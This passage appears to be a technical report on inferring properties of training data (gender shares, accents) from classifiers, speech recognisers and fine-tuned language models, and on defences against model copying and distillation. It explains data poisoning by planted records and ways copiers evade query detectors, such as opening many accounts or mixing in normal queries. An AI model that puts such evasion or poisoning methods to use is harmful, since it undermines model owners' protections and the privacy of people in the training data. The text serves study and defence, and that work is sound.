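In these experiments, the investigator knew the target's model type and received its confidence values. Suri and colleagues also tested their attack without these advantages, measuring its average accuracy at distinguishing a share of 50% from ten other shares between 0 and 100%. This is harder than the choice in the table when the other share is close to 50%.

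When the attack inferred the share of women in census training data, its accuracy averaged 82.5% if both the target and the shadow models were neural networks with two layers. Giving the shadow models a third layer made no difference. Accuracy fell to 69.7% when the shadow models were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and to 56.6% when they were linear models. The investigator can work without knowing the target's exact design, as long as her shadow models can learn patterns of similar complexity. With photographs, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 71.0% when the owner had trained the target from scratch but the investigator saved effort by building her shadow models on a public face-recognition network.

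If the target returns only labels, the divergence formula divides by zero, so the attack replaces each label with confidence values of 0.99 and 0.01. For a classifier with two labels, the attack then amounts to counting how often the target and each shadow model disagree. Another version of the attack estimates confidence values by querying ten slightly altered copies of each input and averaging the labels.

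| Target and property | Confidence values | Labels | Labels for ten nearby inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records, women | 82.5% | 77.3% | 80.5% |
| Celebrity photographs, women | 85.3% | 77.8% | 79.3% |
| Hand X-rays, younger patients | 99.8% | 96.3% | 97.1% |

This attack does 4 to 8 percentage points worse when the confidence values are hidden, a much smaller drop than for someone trying to recover a model's parameters from labels alone. The investigator wants to learn one fact about the whole training set, so she can combine weak evidence from many labels.

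Computing time is a smaller obstacle than it was for earlier attacks. With only five shadow models per make-up, the attack averaged 73.0% on the share of women in census data, compared with 82.5% for 50 models and 89.7% for 400. But the investigator still needs data like the owner's. In all these experiments, she drew it from the same collection as the trainer, though she never used the same records.

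### Planting records in the training data

An investigator who can add records to the training set can infer its make-up much more easily. Suppose several banks train a joint classifier, and one wants to know how many of the others' customers are women who work in sales, most of whom repay. It contributes 30 invented records of such women, all labelled "defaulted". If the other banks have ten such customers, the classifier learns that they default, and if they have a hundred, it learns that they repay. The bank can tell which is the case with a few queries. Chase and colleagues achieved over 90% accuracy with labels alone when 9 to 10% of the training records were planted, even for a random feature that had nothing to do with the task. In *SNAP*, Chaudhari, Abascal and colleagues (2022) modelled how the planted records shift the target's confidence values, which reduced the number of shadow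 models needed from hundreds to at most four. On census data, they distinguished a share of 1% from 3.5% with 96% accuracy by planting 0.4% of the records. These attackers have black-box access to the finished model, but they also control part of its training data, which an outsider studying a commercial speech recogniser usually doesn't.

### From unequal errors to unequal data

People often blame a speech recogniser's mistakes with some group on a lack of training data from that group. This inference is an informal version of the Loss Test and has the same weakness, which is that the group's recordings might be harder for any recogniser.

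Speech recognisers are usually measured by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken. Khandelwal, Jyothi and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Adaptation of ASR for Accented Speech*, found that Google's recogniser had a rate of 22.3% for Indian accents, 1.7 times its rate of 13.2% for US accents. A plausible explanation is that Google trained the recogniser on too little Indian speech.

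The same paper shows why a high error rate on a group's speech doesn't imply that the training data contained little of it. Google's recogniser for the sound in videos got only 13.8% of words wrong on the same Indian clips, which the researchers attribute to its better handling of low-quality sound. Google's recogniser for Indian English did worse on these clips than the US one, again apparently because of the sound quality. Someone judging by errors alone would conclude that it had the least Indian training data of the three.

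The researchers also trained their own recognisers, so they knew how much accented speech was in the training data. They started each one from a model trained on US-accented audiobooks and trained it further on one accent.

| Accent | Accented speech collected | Errors of the researchers' own recogniser | Errors of Google's standard recogniser | Errors of Google's video recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
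| Indian | 37 hours | 28.0% | 22.3% | 13.8% |
| Australian | 35 hours | 24.4% | 23.5% | 11.1% |
| British | 80 hours | 25.1% | 20.8% | not reported |

About 85% of each collection went into training. The Indian recogniser made more errors than the Australian one, although the two had nearly equal amounts of speech. The British recogniser had more than twice as much speech as the Australian one but made slightly more errors. Ranking the three collections by size from the error rates would make the Australian collection, which is the smallest, appear to be the largest.

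A newer measurement confirms that the gap is widespread. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine open recognisers on a public collection of read speech. All nine made more errors with Indian than with US accents, from 1.2 times as many for Granite-Speech-8B to 2.5 times as many for Whisper-large-v3:

| Recogniser | Indian accents | US accents |
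|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | 25.2% | 16.4% |
| Whisper-small | 17.6% | 11.5% |
| Whisper-medium | 13.2% | 8.8% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 11.1% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 7.8% | 5.8% |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 7.2% | 5.8% |
| Granite-Speech-2B | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 12.9% | 10.6% |

The largest gap arose because Whisper-large-v3 added words that nobody had spoken. These made up half of its errors with Indian accents, and many of them came from loops in which it repeated a phrase. It replaced fewer words with wrong ones than the two smaller Whisper models did. When the researchers inserted long silences into the recordings, its error rate fell from 19.2% to 14.5% for Indian accents and rose from 7.7% to 30.4% for accents from England. The group with more errors changed even though the training data was the same.

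Several other explanations can produce a gap without any shortage of data:

- The recordings may differ in more than accent. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a test of dictation software, 25 of 90 spoken messages had a mostly South Asian accent according to an accent classifier, and 16 of those 25 had a fan running in the background.
- Some words may sound alike in one accent but not in another. Khandelwal and colleagues note that many Indian speakers pronounce "veil" and "wail" the same way, so more training speech wouldn't help a recogniser to distinguish them by sound.
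- The groups may differ in other traits. In a collection where everyone read from the same set of sentences, Whisper-large-v3 got 8.2% of words wrong for native speakers of English and 3.8% for native speakers of Mandarin. Ginjala and colleagues explain that the native English speakers were disproportionately Black and Native American, and that Black speakers had the highest error rate with every recogniser.
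- For a classifier, the groups may have a different mix of correct labels. Suppose the bank's classifier is right about 95% of people who repay and 60% of people who default, whatever their sex. If 10% of women and 30% of men default, its accuracy is 91.5% for women and 84.5% for men.

The ranking of accents by error rate can reverse. In *PAREDA* (2026), which uses recordings of people discussing research, two of three speech recognisers made fewer errors with Indian than with Australian speakers when one person was talking alone.

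A shortage of data is still one cause of unequal errors. According to the survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), rebalancing the training data often narrows gaps between genders, age groups and accents. In *Gender Representation in French Broadcast Corpora and Its Impact on ASR Performance*, Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2019) used training data that they knew contained too few women, and their recogniser did worse on women overall. But the size of the gap depended on who was speaking, and it could disappear for women who were used to speaking on air if there was enough data.

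Other experiments found a weaker or less regular link. *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?* (2022) describes an experiment that varied the share of women in the training data and did not establish any effect on the error rate. In *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (2024), adding training data reduced errors overall but widened the relative gap between speakers from different regions.

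Comparing products can rule out the explanation that a group's speech is equally hard for every recogniser. In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025), Google's recogniser got 26% of words wrong for African American speakers and 16% for white speakers, while IBM's got 21% wrong for both. The difference must come from the products, but it could come from their design as easily as from their training data. Ginjala and colleagues say they couldn't fully separate the two in their own comparison.

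A gap is strong evidence of skewed training data only if it appears much more often when the data is skewed than when it is balanced. Suppose 90% of recognisers trained on skewed data show a gap of a certain size, but so do 60% of those trained on balanced data. If you thought there was a 50% chance that a recogniser's data was skewed, seeing the gap should raise that to only 60%. Nobody knows the real percentages for commercial recognisers. *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness* (2025) notes that researchers have paid little attention to how the make-up of training data affects errors on accents absent from that data.

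### Testing for a shortage with a control

Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson (2022), in *Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts*, designed an audit that measures how large a gap balanced data would produce. The auditor chooses the make-up that the training data should have had, such as equal numbers of men and women, and collects data with that make-up. She then proceeds in five steps:

1. Train a shadow model on the balanced data.
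2. Train a simple classifier to tell the target from the shadow model by how accurate each is on batches of queries.
3. Measure how much better this classifier does on batches of men than on batches of women.
4. Repeat the experiment many times with a model of her own, also trained on balanced data, in place of the target. This shows how large a difference arises by chance.
5. Conclude that the target's data was skewed if its difference exceeds a threshold set from those repetitions.

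The method relies on overfitting, the tendency of models to be more accurate on inputs that closely resemble their training records. A target trained mostly on men has more records that resemble a new man than a new woman. It may therefore be more accurate than the shadow model on men and less accurate on women, even though their overall accuracy is about the same. Measuring accuracy separately for each group reveals this difference.

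In the researchers' tests, the audit ranked a skewed model above a balanced one between 80% and 100% of the time. The control models are tested on the same records, which removes two of the main rival explanations, because harder inputs or a different mix of labels in one group would affect both sides of the comparison.

The auditor has to know the target's learning algorithm and its settings. Juarez and colleagues point out that the choice of algorithm or features can cause unequal accuracy, so an auditor who guesses wrongly may mistake a difference in design for a shortage of data. The audit also assumes that the women in the target's training data resemble those in hers and differ only in number. To audit Google's recogniser, she would need to train many recognisers of similar quality, which few outsiders could afford.

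### Asking a language model for typical examples

A language model can write new text that resembles its training data, so an investigator can generate many examples and count how many have a given property. This doesn't work with a speech recogniser, which outputs only text and so can't generate example speakers to count. Huang, Yadav and colleagues tested the idea in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025). They fine-tuned three open models (Llama-1, Pythia and Llama-3, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters), which means they trained them further on a specialised data set.

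The data consisted of patients' questions and doctors' answers. For the main experiment, the researchers made training sets of 6,500 conversations in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were women, with three sets for each share. They trained models to predict either only the doctor's answer (question-answering mode) or the whole conversation (chat-completion mode), including the patient's question, where the patient's sex usually appears.

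The first attack needs only black-box access and no data. The investigator gives the model three prompts, such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question," and collects 2,000 continuations of each. She has GPT-4o label the patient in each continuation as female, male or unclear, then calculates the share of women among the clear cases.

The second attack uses shadow models. The investigator fine-tunes five or six of them for each of seven shares of women in the training data, from 20% to 80%. She generates about 100,000 texts per prompt from each model and measures how often certain words appear. She then trains a meta-classifier to predict the share from these frequencies and applies it to the target's outputs. The most useful words for Llama-1 in chat-completion mode included "her", "his" and "female". Huang and colleagues call this grey-box access because the investigator sees only the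 target's outputs but also knows how the owner fine-tuned the model and has similar conversations of her own.

The table gives the average error in percentage points over the three shares. Answering "50%" every time would give an average error of 13.3 points.

| Model | Mode | Counting generated patients | Word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | Question answering | 17.8 | 8.5 |
| Pythia | Question answering | 26.8 | 13.1 |
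| Llama-3 | Question answering | 14.5 | 8.8 |
| Llama-1 | Chat completion | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Pythia | Chat completion | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3 | Chat completion | 1.1 | 3.9 |

In chat-completion mode, the simpler attack was very precise. For Llama-3, 500 generated texts were enough to bring the error below 2 points. In question-answering mode, the attack was worse than always answering "50%". The models had hardly learned to write patients' questions from the new data, so their output reflected their earlier training instead. Without fine-tuning, 64% of the patients Llama-1 generated were women. When the true share of women was 30%, the attack's estimate for the fine-tuned model was about 67%.

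Asking the models directly what percentage of patients in their training data were women didn't work. The two Llama models' answers were off by an average of 13 to 16 percentage points, and Pythia produced no answer.

The researchers also estimated what share of 50,000 conversations concerned mental disorders (5.1%), digestive disorders (12.7%) and childbirth (10.6%). Doctors and patients both mention the diagnosis, so this time counting generated texts worked better in question-answering mode too. In chat-completion mode, the errors were 0.6 to 1.9 points for mental disorders and 1.4 to 1.8 for digestive disorders. These errors are small in absolute terms, but 1.9 points is more than a third of 5.1%. For Pythia, the estimate for mental disorders was no better than one from the model before fine-tuning.

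For childbirth, the errors were 4.6 to 7.0 points, or at least two fifths of the true share. Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training had made the models avoid the subject. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the errors were largest for Llama-1 and Pythia, which had not learned to follow instructions before the researchers trained them.

All of these models had learned from a single, narrow data set in their last stage of training, and the investigator knew its subject. The shadow-model attack also depended on knowing which model the owner had started from. Using Llama-3 for the shadow models and Llama-1 as the target made little difference in chat-completion mode. In question-answering mode, however, it raised the error at true shares of 30% and 70% from about 7 points to 20, no better than answering "50%" both times.

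## Defences and what they cost

The owner of a deployed model can make copying harder by returning less information, watching for suspicious queries or altering the answers. The owner can also try to prove afterwards that a rival's model is a copy. These measures do little to hide the make-up of the training data.

### Returning less information

The simplest protection is to round the confidence values or return only the label. Rounding to two decimals hardly moved the boundary in the earlier example of a copied logistic regression. Returning only labels does more, especially when there are many categories. Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2022), in *HODA*, copied two classifiers of the same design with 50,000 unrelated photographs each:

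| Target | Target's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy, from confidence values | Surrogate's accuracy, from labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 kinds | 94.4% | 78.9% | 71.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 kinds | 76.4% | 60.4% | 32.9% |

This protection also makes the classifier less useful to honest users. A loan officer who sees only "repaid" can't tell which applicants are borderline and send them to a colleague for a second look. A copier can make up for the missing values by sending more queries, about three times as many in the experiments by Pal and colleagues. Commercial language models already return little more than text, and people still train on it.

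### Spotting a copier by her queries

A copier without suitable inputs must send whatever she can find or invent, so her queries as a whole look different from an honest customer's. PRADA (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) measures the distance between each new query and the most similar earlier query from the same customer. These distances roughly follow a bell curve for honest customers, but not for a copier who makes her queries by altering a few starting inputs. PRADA raises an alarm when the distances fail a statistical test for a bell curve.

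HODA measures how hard each query is for the classifier. The owner saves copies of the classifier at several points during training, and every saved copy labels each incoming query. The query's hardness is the number of the earliest copy whose label all later copies share. For example, if five copies, numbered 0 to 4, label a picture "cat", "dog", "dog", "dog" and "dog", its hardness is 1. Most inputs that the classifier was built for have low hardness, while unrelated pictures have high hardness.

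HODA then works out what share of a customer's queries falls at each level and compares these shares with the usual ones:

distance = 1 − correlation between the two lists of shares

Suppose the usual shares are 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5%. A customer with shares of 55, 22, 11, 6 and 6% has a distance of about 0.002, and one with 10, 20, 20, 20 and 30% has a distance of 1.84. The alarm threshold is the largest distance among 40,000 random batches of normal inputs. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with five saved copies and batches of 100 queries, the threshold was 0.044, so only the second customer would trigger the alarm.

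Sadeghzadeh and colleagues simulated 10,000 copiers for each attack on this classifier. The table shows the percentage that each method caught. VarDetect, the third method, compares compressed versions of a customer's inputs with compressed versions of normal inputs. HODA used 11 saved copies in this test.

| Method | Queries seen | Altered seeds | Unrelated photographs, CIFAR-100 | Unrelated photographs, Tiny ImageNet |
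|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PRADA | 500 | 96.7 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| VarDetect | 100 | 100 | 0.7 | 16.6 |
| VarDetect | 500 | 100 | 73.8 | 100 |
| HODA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If the owner blocks a copier after 100 queries, the copier's surrogate is only 17 to 18% accurate, compared with 79 to 80% after all 50,000 queries.

HODA requires extra computing, since 11 models have to label every query. It also sometimes flags honest customers. It wrongly flagged only 0.02% of simulated honest users when they sent pictures from the target's own test set, but 5.27% when they sent photographs of the same kinds of objects from another collection. For a service with 100,000 honest customers, those rates would mean 20 and 5,270 false alarms. Raising the threshold from 0.154 to 0.25 removed almost all of the extra alarms and hardly affected detection. But an owner who doesn't know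 how customers' inputs will differ from the test set can't be sure what threshold to choose.

The easiest way around such a detector is to open more accounts. If each account stops just short of 100 queries, a copier needs about 500 accounts to make 50,000 queries. That would deter a student, but Anthropic alleges that three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A copier can also mix in normal inputs. If nine out of ten queries are normal, copying takes ten times as many queries, but with that mix HODA couldn't reliably catch copiers who used unrelated photographs on the CIFAR-10 classifier, even after 4,000 queries. HODA is designed to catch copiers who lack normal data, whereas a rival lender can send her own customers' applications, which wouldn't look unusual.

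### Can any detector be reliable?

In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2022), Ari Karchmer studied defences that run in a reasonable time and judge customers by a statistical analysis of their queries. He proved that no such defence can guarantee both that honest customers can use the model freely and that anyone copying it is stopped, even when the model is as simple as a decision tree of moderate size. The proof relies on a standard assumption in cryptography that solving certain equations takes an impractically long time when some of the answers are wrong.

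The proof uses covert learning, in which the copier constructs queries that no efficient test can tell apart from innocent ones, but keeps a secret that lets her extract what she needs from the answers. This is similar to encryption, where a message looks like noise to anyone without the key.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that existing copiers can evade existing detectors. It also covers only what the owner can learn from the queries themselves. It doesn't cover evidence such as payment details, network addresses and reports from other companies, which Anthropic relied on for its attributions.

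An owner who can't detect copying can still limit the number of answers. *OML* (2024), which is about distributing models while their owners keep control over their use, proves that no such scheme is perfectly secure against someone with unlimited computing power and unlimited queries. It also derives a cap on the number N of answers:

N < c · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

Here d measures the complexity of the model, ε is the copy's error, δ is the chance that the copier fails, and c is a constant. An owner who wants to keep copies from getting within 10% of the target, instead of 5%, has to cut the cap to about a quarter of its size. The cap also stops honest customers who need many answers, and it protects the model only if the owner can tell which accounts belong to the same person.

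### Altering the answers

An owner can give suspicious customers answers that are bad to learn from instead of blocking them. The simplest method, adding random errors, is weak. If a service gives the wrong one of two labels 20% of the time, at random, a copier who asks about the same input 15 times and takes the majority answer is wrong only 0.4% of the time. The service could give the same wrong answer every time an input is repeated, but the copier could then ask about 15 nearly identical inputs. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) proves that, for a class of attacks on two-label classifiers, random alterations increase the number of queries needed by only a logarithmic factor.

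Prediction poisoning chooses its errors deliberately. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz introduced it in *Prediction Poisoning* (2020), where the owner changes the confidence values so that they push the surrogate's training in the wrong direction. They report that it multiplied the copier's error rate by up to 85 with little effect on honest users. *QUEEN* (2024) gives a simple rule for reversing a training step:

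altered answer = 2 × surrogate's output − target's true output

Suppose the bank's classifier gives an applicant 0.92 for "repaid" and the surrogate gives 0.80. The defence returns 0.68 instead, and training on that answer moves the surrogate down from 0.80 as strongly as the true answer would have moved it up. However, the owner can't see the surrogate and has to estimate its output. Full reversal can also be impossible. If the surrogate gave 0.40, the altered answer would have to be −0.12, which isn't a probability.

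An honest user who receives an altered confidence value, such as 0.68, still gets the right label but a misleading idea of the risk. If the alterations never change the label, the copier can ignore the confidence values and train on labels alone, so this defence can never be much stronger than withholding the values.

A related defence trains several models that agree on normal inputs and disagree on unusual ones, so the answers to unusual queries are inconsistent. Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi published it in 2021, and Sadeghzadeh and colleagues quote their results in the HODA paper. The defence reduced the surrogate's accuracy from 85.4% to 68.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 53.0% to 41.2% on CIFAR-100. In the HODA experiments with unrelated photographs, surrogates reached 67 to 71% on CIFAR-10 and 23 to 33% on CIFAR-100 when the model returned only labels. The set-ups differed, but the more elaborate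 defence doesn't look clearly better than returning only labels.

### Protecting language models

Antidistillation sampling, which Savani, Trockman and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies the idea of poisoning to text. Before the model picks each token, the owner uses a small proxy model to estimate how much a student model trained on the output would learn from each candidate. The owner then lowers the probability of the most instructive tokens. The resulting reasoning traces still lead to an answer, but a student learns less from them. The owner can choose how strongly to poison the traces, but stronger poisoning lowers the model's own accuracy more. A copier could respond by having another model rewrite the traces or by training only on final answers that she can check.

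The joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends both detection and altered answers. The agencies ask developers to

- detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, including new accounts that immediately reach their usage limit
- subtly alter the responses to suspected distillers, so that they gain less
- share information with cloud providers and resellers, because a campaign spread over many services may not stand out on any one of them.

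Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs and defences. The signs include round-the-clock activity with no human pattern and groups of accounts that behave alike. Developers can limit how deeply the model reasons, vary its style and its route to correct answers, or switch a suspected distiller to a weaker model without notice. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, considers the secret alterations the most striking recommendation.

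Secrecy makes mistakes more harmful to honest customers. A company that processes documents overnight runs around the clock, as a distiller does. If a developer mistakes it for one, it gets worse answers and doesn't know to appeal, whereas a customer whose account is blocked can complain. The agencies reserve alterations for cases in which the developer is confident, but that helps only if the detector is reliable.

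Distillers may also notice countermeasures. According to the advisory, the Chinese companies already test the quality of the answers they get to detect them, and automatically switch to another route when one is blocked. Lawfare doubted that an earlier White House plan against distillation would worry Chinese laboratories much.

Anthropic reported that such measures cut the reasoning text extracted from Claude by 90 to 99%, which is still the clearest figure on their effect. The company measured this itself and can count only the distillers it recognises. The figure also measures the amount of text distillers obtained, which is a poor guide to how much their models improved.

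### Proving that a model is a copy

An owner who can't prevent copying may still be able to prove it, for example by planting a watermark, a set of deliberately wrong answers that a surrogate will learn. DAWN (Szyller et al., 2021) gives wrong labels to fewer than 0.5% of each customer's queries and records which ones.

Suppose the bank watermarks its classifier by planting wrong labels on 200 of a copier's 40,000 applications. It later sends the same 200 applications to a rival's classifier, which gives the planted label for 150 of them. An independent classifier might make the same mistakes on 40. The bank then has very strong evidence of copying, but it has also given some honest applicants the wrong decision. For loans or medical images, even one wrong answer in 200 may be unacceptable. The copier can try to remove the watermark by dropping answers that look inconsistent with those for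 similar inputs.

Dataset inference, which Maini, Yaghini and Papernot introduced in 2021, does not affect honest users because the classifier never has to give wrong answers. A classifier usually places its own training records further from the boundary between labels than new records, and a copy keeps some of this difference. The owner looks for it by comparing how the suspect model treats the owner's training records and similar records that were never used. In the original experiments, about 50 records were enough to identify a copy with more than 99% confidence. Szyller and colleagues later found that the test can wrongly identify a model as a copy if its developer independently collected similar data, which could happen with two banks that lend to the same kind of people.

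Both methods require access to the suspect model, and neither undoes the copying. They help most against a competitor who can be sued and least against a fraudster who keeps the copy private.

### Why differential privacy doesn't hide proportions

Withholding the confidence values hardly hinders the KL Divergence Attack, so an owner who wants to prevent property inference needs something else. The obvious candidate is differential privacy, the standard protection for individual records, which adds random noise to a computation. It requires that

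P(M(D1) = t) / P(M(D2) = t) ≤ e^ε

for every possible result t and any two data sets D1 and D2 that differ in at most one record. M is the noisy computation, such as training a classifier, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 0.12, any given classifier is at most 1.13 times as likely to result from one data set as from the other. Someone who examines the classifier therefore learns very little about whether a particular customer was in the data.

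The limit does not protect the share of women in the training set. Changing that share from half to a fifth in a set of 20,000 customers means changing 6,000 records. Applying the limit 6,000 times gives e^720, which is too large to be a useful constraint.

The bank could even publish the share of women under differential privacy. The usual method adds random noise to the count, typically about 1/ε, or eight people for ε = 0.12. Among 20,000 people, that would change the published share by only about 0.04 percentage points. Differential privacy is designed to let people learn about a group without learning about its members.

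Ateniese and colleagues made a similar argument in 2013 against three ways of adding noise. If the owner adds it to the data before training, the classifier learns from the altered data, which is also what the attacker wants to know about. If the owner adds it to the outputs, an attacker who has the program can switch it off, though one with only black-box access can't. If the owner adds it during training, the classifier still has to learn the general patterns to work.

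The researchers tested the third case on internet traffic. They used K-means, which sorts unlabelled records into groups. It starts with random centres, assigns each record to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its records and repeats until the centres stop moving. They ran ordinary and differentially private versions on 70 training sets, some with traffic to Google and some without, and plotted the centres. In both versions, the centres were in clearly different places depending on whether the data included Google traffic.

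The result is unsurprising, because each centre is an average over many records, and noise that hides one record hardly moves it. The evidence is thin, since the researchers show plots but give no success rate and don't state how much noise they added. As in the accent experiment, the property was all or nothing.

Suri and colleagues later measured how differential privacy affects the KL Divergence Attack's average accuracy at inferring the share of women in census records. Accuracy was 82.5% without differential privacy. It fell to 69.3% with ε = 1 and 73.4% with ε = 0.12, but only because the attacker's shadow models did not match the target. When she trained them with the same noise, accuracy rose to 86.4% and 91.5% respectively. An attacker can often avoid the mismatch, because organisations that use differential privacy tend to publish their settings.

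Other kinds of noise also failed or damaged the classifier too much. Flipping 40% of the training labels reduced the attack's accuracy on census records to 70.0%, but also lowered the classifier's accuracy by 3 points. On celebrity photographs, flipping the same share of labels left the classifier barely better than guessing. Training classifiers to withstand slightly altered images made the share of women easier to infer, until the alterations were so strong that the classifier's accuracy fell from 91.6% to 75.7%. Suri and colleagues conclude that these methods work mostly by preventing the classifier from learning its task well.

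*Lessons Learned* tests property unlearning, a method meant to remove information about the training data from a finished neural network. The owner trains a meta-classifier like the attacker's, then adjusts the network's parameters until the meta-classifier can no longer infer what the data contained. This stopped that meta-classifier but not others built for the same purpose, apparently because they used different parts of the network. The paper reports only a small loss of accuracy, while Suri and colleagues describe the losses as large.

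### Changing the data before training

A more reliable approach is to change the fact the attacker is trying to find. Suppose the bank has records of 14,000 men and 6,000 women and wants to hide this ratio. It can discard 8,000 of the men's records at random and train on 6,000 of each. An attacker can then learn that half the training records were women's, but not the original ratio. If the bank doesn't want to discard 40% of its records, it can repeat women's records until the numbers match.

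Suri and colleagues tested both methods. The table shows the attack's average accuracy when the owner discarded records, first for an attacker who ignored this and then for one who prepared her shadow models' data the same way the owner did.

| Target and property | No protection | Records discarded | Records discarded, attacker does the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records, women | 82.5% | 56.7% | 80.4% |
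| Hand X-rays, younger patients | 99.8% | 59.1% | 50.0% |
| Celebrity photographs, women | 85.3% | 53.7% | 64.7% |

The classifiers lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. Repeating records instead reduced the attack to between 52% and 60%, and lowered the classifiers' accuracy by about one point.

The last column shows that the protection partly depends on secrecy. For census records, an attacker who copied the owner's procedure regained almost all of her accuracy. Discarding records may also give clues to the original ratio, since a more lopsided data set ends up smaller, and a classifier trained on fewer records behaves differently. An owner could reduce this risk by always cutting the data set to the same size, whatever the original ratio, but that would waste more data.

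A small average loss of accuracy can hide larger changes for particular groups. On census records, balancing the sexes changed precision and recall for white and non-white people by up to about 2%. On the X-rays, precision changed by as much as 20%, rising for some groups and falling for others.

The owner also has to know which property to hide. Balancing the data by sex does not hide customers' ages or incomes, and balancing each further property means discarding or repeating more records. A speech recogniser's developer who wanted to hide speakers' accents, ages and sexes might have few usable recordings left.

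### Adjusting a finished language model

Resampling requires the original data and a new training run. In *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) looked for a protection that owners can add to a finished language model. They used alignment methods, which developers normally use to make models helpful and harmless, to change how often a model's output shows the property. The study is not evidence that ordinary alignment training hides anything about the training data.

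The main test reused the doctors' conversations with 30%, 50% or 70% women. The owner has the trained model write many conversations and labels each patient as male or female. The study then compares two ways of moving the output towards 50% women:

- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) forms pairs of generated texts, one with a woman and one with a man. If the model generates too few women, training makes the text with the woman more likely and the other less likely, and the reverse if it generates too many.
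- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) generates 500 texts at a time, rewards those that bring the share closer to 50%, adjusts the model and repeats until the share is within 3 percentage points.

The table gives the attacks' average error in percentage points for Llama-1 models that had learned to write whole conversations. Answering "50%" every time would give an error of about 13 points.

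| Protection | Counting generated patients | Word frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Discarding records before training | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| DPO | 17.4 | 6.9 |
| GRPO | 13.6 | 8.2 |

Both methods defeated the simple attack of counting patients. The precision of the attack based on word frequencies fell by a factor of two to two and a half, but it still did much better than guessing. Discarding records protected equally well against both attacks.

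DPO is a weaker defence than its error of 17.4 points makes it look. A model that always generated 50% women would give an error of about 13 points, so a higher figure means that the models overshot the 50% target. Their output was on average only 4.3 points from that target, which fits an error of 17.4 only if nearly all the models trained on few women now generated more than half women, and nearly all those trained on many women generated fewer than half. An attacker who knew this could reverse her conclusion.

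Rewording the prompts also weakened the protection. On four prompts that the owner had not used in training, the counting attack's error was 11.7 points with DPO and 7.6 with GRPO, compared with 4.2 without protection. On those prompts, the frequency of the word "her" followed the true share of women almost as closely after DPO or GRPO as before. The study did not test an attacker who applies the same defence to their own shadow models, although this kind of attacker did best against Suri and colleagues' defences.

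It is hard to judge from the doctors' conversations how much the defences reduce quality, because the original Llama-1 scored as well as the models trained on those conversations. A second test, on medical calculations, is more informative. Training on such problems raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 17% to 37% correct, and the score stayed at 37% with either method. Discarding records lowered it to 35%. However, the counting attack revealed little in this test even without protection. It had to determine whether 3%, 5% or 7% of the problems used a certain kidney formula, and it was off by an average of 1.0 percentage point, compared with 1.3 for always answering "5%".

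### Secrecy against outside audits

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method could hide things that ought to be public, such as demographic biases in training data. Defences against copying can also hinder public scrutiny. A consumer group that tests the bank's classifier with thousands of invented applications behaves much like someone trying to copy it. A detector may block the group, and if the bank secretly alters its answers instead, the group may publish wrong results.

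In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) propose an audit that reveals less about the model. The auditor submits one applicant from each group, and the owner returns only a comparison of the two decisions. For a man and a woman, the answer is 1 if the classifier favours the man, −1 if it favours the woman and 0 if it treats them alike.

These answers are enough to measure the gap between the groups. Suppose the auditor submits 1,000 random pairs and gets 180 answers of 1, 80 of −1 and 740 of 0. The approval rate is then 10 percentage points higher for men than for women, because (180 − 80) / 1,000 = 0.10. An answer of 0 doesn't reveal whether the bank approved or refused both applicants. But when there are only two possible decisions, an answer of 1 or −1 reveals both, so this audit protects a fair model better than an unfair one.

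To save queries, the auditor learns a bias probe, a rule that predicts the comparisons. She starts with a large set of candidate rules, asks only about applicants on whom the remaining candidates disagree, and drops every candidate that an answer contradicts. The finished probe can also show where the disparities are largest. On COMPAS records, they were larger for non-white people with several earlier arrests.

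Ajarra and Basu measure what the owner gives away by counting the models that are still consistent with the answers:

leakage = log2(number of possible models at the start / number still possible)

If the answers narrow 1,000 possible models down to 20, the leakage is 5.64 bits. In experiments on COMPAS and two other public data sets, the comparisons leaked much less than an audit that first copies the model. After 1,000 queries, they generally gave more accurate estimates of the gap than the two simpler audits tested, although copying gave an almost perfect estimate when it identified the model. Choosing a limited set of comparisons that would identify the model is NP-complete, so deliberate copying is hard in the worst case, but this doesn't guarantee that a particular model is safe.

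The method can also handle an owner who falsifies some answers to appear fair. The auditor submits several similar groups of applicants instead of one and uses the most common answer. In five runs on COMPAS in which the owner could falsify each answer with 40% probability, the average error in the estimated gap rose only from 0.019 to 0.021. The guarantee holds only if this probability is below one half, so it fails against an owner who shows the auditor a different, fairer model throughout.

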